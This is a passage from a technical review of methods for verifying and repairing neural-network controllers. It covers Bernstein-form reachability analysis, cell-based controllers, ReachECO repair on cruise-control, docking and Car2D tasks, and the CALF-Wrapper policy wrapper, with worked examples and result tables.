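Developers can also choose a type of network that suits verification. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) analyses networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form. On an interval, such a polynomial stays between its smallest and largest coefficients, which makes it easy to bound. For example, $2z(1-z)$ on $[0,1]$ has the coefficients 0, 1 and 0, so the upper bound is 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. Cutting the interval in half gives the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the right, so the upper bound becomes exact. The Bernstein form helps a tool find tight bounds, but it does not make the controller's behaviour safer.

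The verification tool, BernBRS, takes a set of outputs and computes its backward reachable set, which contains the inputs that can lead to those outputs. Suppose that a plant in state $x$ moves to a state within $0.5x\pm0.05$ and the goal is $|x|\le0.2$. Every state with $|x|\le0.3$ is certain to reach the goal in one step, and no state with $|x|>0.5$ can. Albool and Shoukry compute an inner set, like $|x|\le0.3$, together with an outer set, like $|x|\le0.5$. If the chosen outputs are unsafe, every input outside the outer set is provably safe for the steps that the network represents.

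The tool tightens the sets by estimating which input or neuron contributes most to the gap between the bounds and splitting it. When it splits several neurons, it first confines each to the narrow range where almost all sampled inputs fall. This creates at most $2p+1$ pieces for $p$ neurons instead of $3^p$, or 11 instead of 243 for five neurons.

One test case is Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot much more complex than the usual verification benchmarks. Albool and Shoukry replace the closed loop with a linearised approximation and merge it into a single Bernstein network. Their guarantee covers this network, which they compare with the original simulator only by experiment. The forces on the robot change abruptly whenever a foot strikes or leaves the ground, and a linear model cannot reproduce this. A starting state proved safe for the approximation could therefore still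 lead to a fall in the simulator.

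## Repairing a controller that fails verification

When a controller fails verification, a developer can train a new one or change the existing one only where the proof failed. A local change leaves the rest of a well-performing controller intact. Finding which decision to change is the hard part, because the mistake may come many steps before the violation.

### A car that brakes too late

One of the test cases in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* is a cruise control task in which a car must not hit the car ahead. The state is the distance between the cars and their closing speed. Every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses an acceleration, and it can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, which is unrealistic because it is about ten times what an ordinary car can do. At closing speed $s$, full braking prevents a crash only if the gap is larger than $s^2/200$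 metres.

Suppose the gap is 15 metres and closes at 40 metres per second. The car therefore needs 8 metres to avoid a crash, but the controller never brakes.

| Decision | Gap | Can full braking still prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 m | Yes |
| 1 | 11 m | Yes |
| 2 | 7 m | No |
| 3 | 3 m | No |

The crash follows decision 3, but braking has to begin by decision 1 to prevent it. A filter that blocks only actions leading to a crash before the next decision would first intervene at decision 3, when every action leads to a crash.

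The states from which a violation is unavoidable form the losing set. In this task a formula describes that set exactly, and a repair only has to forbid actions that lead into it. For most plants the losing set is unknown, and computing it exactly can be intractable or undecidable.

Retraining the network on the failed runs can cause new failures in other states, because the same weights determine the action in every state. An update that teaches the car to brake at 11 metres can also change what it does at 50. Alternating between retraining and verification is therefore not guaranteed to end.

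### One action per cell

A local repair is much easier if the controller divides the state space into cells and chooses a single action in each. Tian and colleagues (2022) build such controllers by adding a layer in front of an ordinary network that replaces each state variable with the lower and upper limits of the interval containing it. With intervals of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every state in the same cell produces the same four numbers, so the network outputs the same action.

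A tool can therefore find the action for a whole cell by running the network once on any state in it. It doesn't need to bound the network's output over a continuous range, so the network's size and activation functions no longer affect precision. At each control step, the tool BBReach cuts the current boxes along the cell borders, runs the network once per piece, encloses the plant's motion under that constant action, and merges neighbouring results. For instance, a box from 0.15 to 0.25 in one variable and from 0.15 to 0.3 in the other overlaps four cells, so it needs four runs. Merging keeps the number of boxes manageable but adds some unreachable states.

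In tests with DDPG, the controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. On seven small tasks, training took 0.8 to 7.6 seconds longer, an increase of 7% to 81%. A more serious drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Piecewise-linear decision networks, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduce this number by using a linear rule in each cell instead of a constant action:

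$$u = b + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n .$$

The network receives the cell and outputs the coefficients $b, c_1, \dots, c_n$. After training, the tool extracts one formula per cell and no longer needs the network. Only the plant's motion and the sets are still approximated. To reach the same reward, a CartPole controller needed 16 cells with linear rules and 254 with constant actions. On the four tasks with published times, training took 6% to 30% longer than for ordinary networks.

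Tian and colleagues verified all 26 of their piecewise-linear controllers. For ordinary networks trained on the same tasks, POLAR succeeded in 20 cases and Verisig 2.0 in nine. The largest speed-up was 438-fold, over Verisig 2.0. Verifying 15 control steps of a quadrotor with 12 state variables took 1,054 seconds, whereas POLAR and Verisig 2.0 got through only two steps with the ordinary networks in two hours. However, the quadrotor controller reached the required reward with just one cell, which makes it a single linear formula per action. This result therefore shows that the task has an easily verified solution, but not that the method can handle a complicated 12-variable controller.

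Networks of logical "and" and "or" neurons can also be easier to verify. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained such networks to imitate ordinary ones on 26 planning tasks. Verification finished within 24 hours for five of the ordinary networks and, with the more successful of two training variants, for 16 of the logical ones. Only four in each group were safe. The comparison favoured the logical networks, because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings per task and kept the network with the best verification result.

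### Searching backwards for a repair

ReachECO, the repair method behind the cruise control example, uses the cells to decide where to intervene. It needs a fixed grid of cells and a finite list of alternative actions, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward in time until one fails. A box fails if its motion before the next decision may touch the unsafe set, or if it may end in a state already known to be losing.
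2. Search for a different action from the failing box that avoids both.
3. If there is none, go back to the box that led to the failing one and search one step deeper. The search now needs an action after which every possible next box also has a safe action.
4. Once every failing box has at least one safe continuation, choose a single action for each cell so that all of them are safe together.
5. Change the controller in those cells and resume the forward computation from the earliest affected step.

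In the braking example, with each state treated as a single point, the first failure is at decision 3, where the gap is 3 metres. No action there avoids a crash, so the search moves back to decision 2, where the gap is 7 metres. Full braking from there leaves 1 metre after two steps, with the cars still closing at 20 metres per second. This gets the car past the time of the original crash, so ReachECO accepts it at first. The forward computation then reaches a crash one step later, and the search moves back to decision 1. Full braking from there stops the gap from closing while 3 metres remain.

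If ReachECO had already recorded a gap of 1 metre at 20 metres per second as a losing state, it would have rejected braking at decision 2 immediately. It therefore records losing states as it finds them.

Step 4 can produce conflicts because each cell can have only one action. For example, two boxes may lie in the same cell when one has to steer left around an obstacle and the other right. A constraint solver first looks for a combination of the stored continuations that avoids the conflict, preferring actions close to the original ones. If there is none, ReachECO goes further back and tries to keep one of the boxes from reaching that cell. If a conflict remains at the initial set, ReachECO returns "unknown".

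Some verification failures come from loose bounds. BBReach's merging can create a box that touches the unsafe set even though none of its parts does. ReachECO therefore recomputes a failing step without merging before it attempts a repair. The bounds can still be loose for other reasons, so the method may change a controller that was already safe.

The repaired controllers in the experiments are digital circuits. A small added circuit detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the action is unchanged. However, an earlier correction can lead the car to states it would not otherwise have reached, so the forward computation has to run again.

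*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* proves that ReachECO is sound and always terminates. It is complete only in the limited sense that it finds a repair if some controller on the same grid would pass the tool's own check, the search tries that controller's actions, and the constraint solver doesn't run out of time. An "unknown" result can therefore mean that the bounds were too loose or the list of actions was too short.

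### Cruise control

ReachECO repaired all five cruise control controllers, which were trained with PPO using different random seeds. The proofs hold for unlimited time because the reachable set stopped growing in every case. They cover about 96% of the states in which the gap is below 100 metres and shrinking but a crash can still be avoided.

Before the repair, the controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs each. Afterwards none crashed, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Nearly all of this gain probably comes from eliminating crashes. A crash subtracts 2,000 points, and if it also ends the run early, replacing it with an average safe run gains about 5,860 points. With crashes in 24.6% of runs, the expected gain is about 1,440, close to the measured 1,427. The repair therefore seems not to have reduced performance much in the runs that were already safe.

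Knowing more about the losing set makes the search much faster. Repair and verification took the following average times for gaps of up to 30 metres.

| What the search knows or tries | Time |
|---|---|
| 11 actions, no record of losing states | 163 s |
| 11 actions, records losing states as it finds them | 29 s |
| 11 actions, starts with an approximate losing set | 11 s |
| Full braking only, records losing states | 5 s |
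| Exact losing set | 3 s |

For gaps of up to 100 metres, the search has to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 actions per step, that gives about 285 billion sequences, too many for the general search to be feasible. Trying only full braking still worked and took 19 seconds, but it relied on knowing beforehand that braking is the right remedy.

The next table compares ReachECO with other repair methods on the 100-metre task. "States changed" is the share of states in which the repaired controller acts differently, and the last column gives the average change on a scale where full braking is 1.

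| Method | Knows the losing set | Proved safe | Time | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Supervised retraining, cell-based controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Supervised retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

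Supervised retraining teaches the network to brake in the states where verification failed and to keep its old actions in a sample of safe states. It succeeded only with the exact losing set, and it changed the controller in far more states than ReachECO did. On the ReLU network, the average change was as small as ReachECO's, but that network crashed in only 12.7% of runs before retraining, so it needed less repair than most of the others.

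STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the smallest gap so far. After 200,000 more training steps, none of five runs had produced a controller that never crashed in simulation, and in some runs the reward fell substantially. The experiment covered only one task and one set of training parameters, so it doesn't show that retraining fails in general.

### Docking and Car2D

Before repair, the worst of the three docking controllers that ReachECO certified broke the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from the initial set. The repair changed 3,309 of roughly 690 million cells and took a little over an hour, including verification. The search took its candidate actions from a simple rule that steers towards the docking point at 0.15 metres per second.

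A change that affects few states can still need a lot of hardware. The correction circuit for those 3,309 cells took about 6,400 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of the chip, which is nearly as many as the 6,900 or so in the whole original controller. Correcting every cell on the border of the safe region, without checking which ones the spacecraft can reach, would have taken at least 120,000.

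For the Car2D controller, ReachECO found the 39-cell repair in 42 seconds, changing only the steering. Most searches looked one step ahead, but seven had to look three. Simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells.

All three tasks have at most four state variables, and more would increase both the number of cells and the computation needed for the backward search. The bounds on the plant's motion are coarse, and each plant needed its own formulas for them. ReachECO also can't repair an ordinary network such as the standard navigation controller, because that network has no cells with constant actions. A developer would have to train a cell-based controller first.

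### Wrapping an unverified policy

A wrapper leaves the trained network unchanged and decides at each step whether to use the network's action. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a network trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback controller already known to reach the goal and stay there. The fallback can be slow or waste energy.

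The wrapper, called CALF-Wrapper, uses the critic that was trained with the network. It first stores the critic's estimate for the starting state. Outside the goal region, if the current estimate exceeds the stored one by at least $\nu$, the wrapper applies the network's action and stores the new estimate. If not, it applies the network's action with probability $p\lambda^t$ at step $t$, where $\lambda<1$, and otherwise uses the fallback. Inside the goal region, it always uses the fallback.

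The proof counts how often the network can act. Each use of the first kind raises the stored estimate by at least $\nu$, and the wrapper caps the critic's output at some value $\bar v$. If $v_0$ is the first estimate, there are at most

$$\frac{\bar v-v_0}{\nu}$$

such uses. The expected number of random uses is at most $p/(1-\lambda)$. Both numbers are finite, so from some step onwards only the fallback acts, and it brings the system to the goal. The argument needs no analysis of the network, which could have any size or even output random actions.

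The theorem doesn't establish when the goal is reached. In the pendulum test, $\nu$ is about 0.0155 and the cap is 0. If the first estimate were −100, the bound would allow about 6,450 uses of the network, but a test run lasts only 200 steps. Performance within a run therefore has to be measured experimentally. The table shows average returns and the share of 100 pendulum runs that ended in the goal region, for a poorly trained and a well-trained network.

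| Controller | Poorly trained network | Well-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373, 100% | −373, 100% |
| Network alone | −1,096, 0% | −341, 77% |
| Wrapper, few random uses | −376, 100% | −203, 100% |
| Wrapper, many random uses | −1,051, 2% | −306, 84% |

With few random uses, the wrapper around the well-trained network performed better than either controller alone, although the fallback supplied 85% of the actions. A poorly trained network can still make performance worse. In an underwater vehicle task, the same setting scored −1,889 with such a network, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

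Malaniya and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't include avoiding collisions. For the navigation robot, the theorem would guarantee that it eventually reaches its goal, but not that it avoids the obstacle on the way. The theorem also depends on a proof for the fallback that holds from any state in which the network might leave the system. A ReachECO proof instead shows that the changed controller avoids the unsafe set from every state in the initial set, under the given equations of motion.

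Other wrappers do address safety. The Simplex architecture switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts danger, and a shield replaces actions that would break a formal rule. For cruise control, a shield could apply full braking whenever the proposed action would lead into the losing set. This would prevent a crash from any state where one is still avoidable, whatever the network does, but it requires the losing set or a safe approximation of it. ReachECO computes the necessary interventions before deployment and builds them into the controller, so the car doesn't need a separate safety check while driving.
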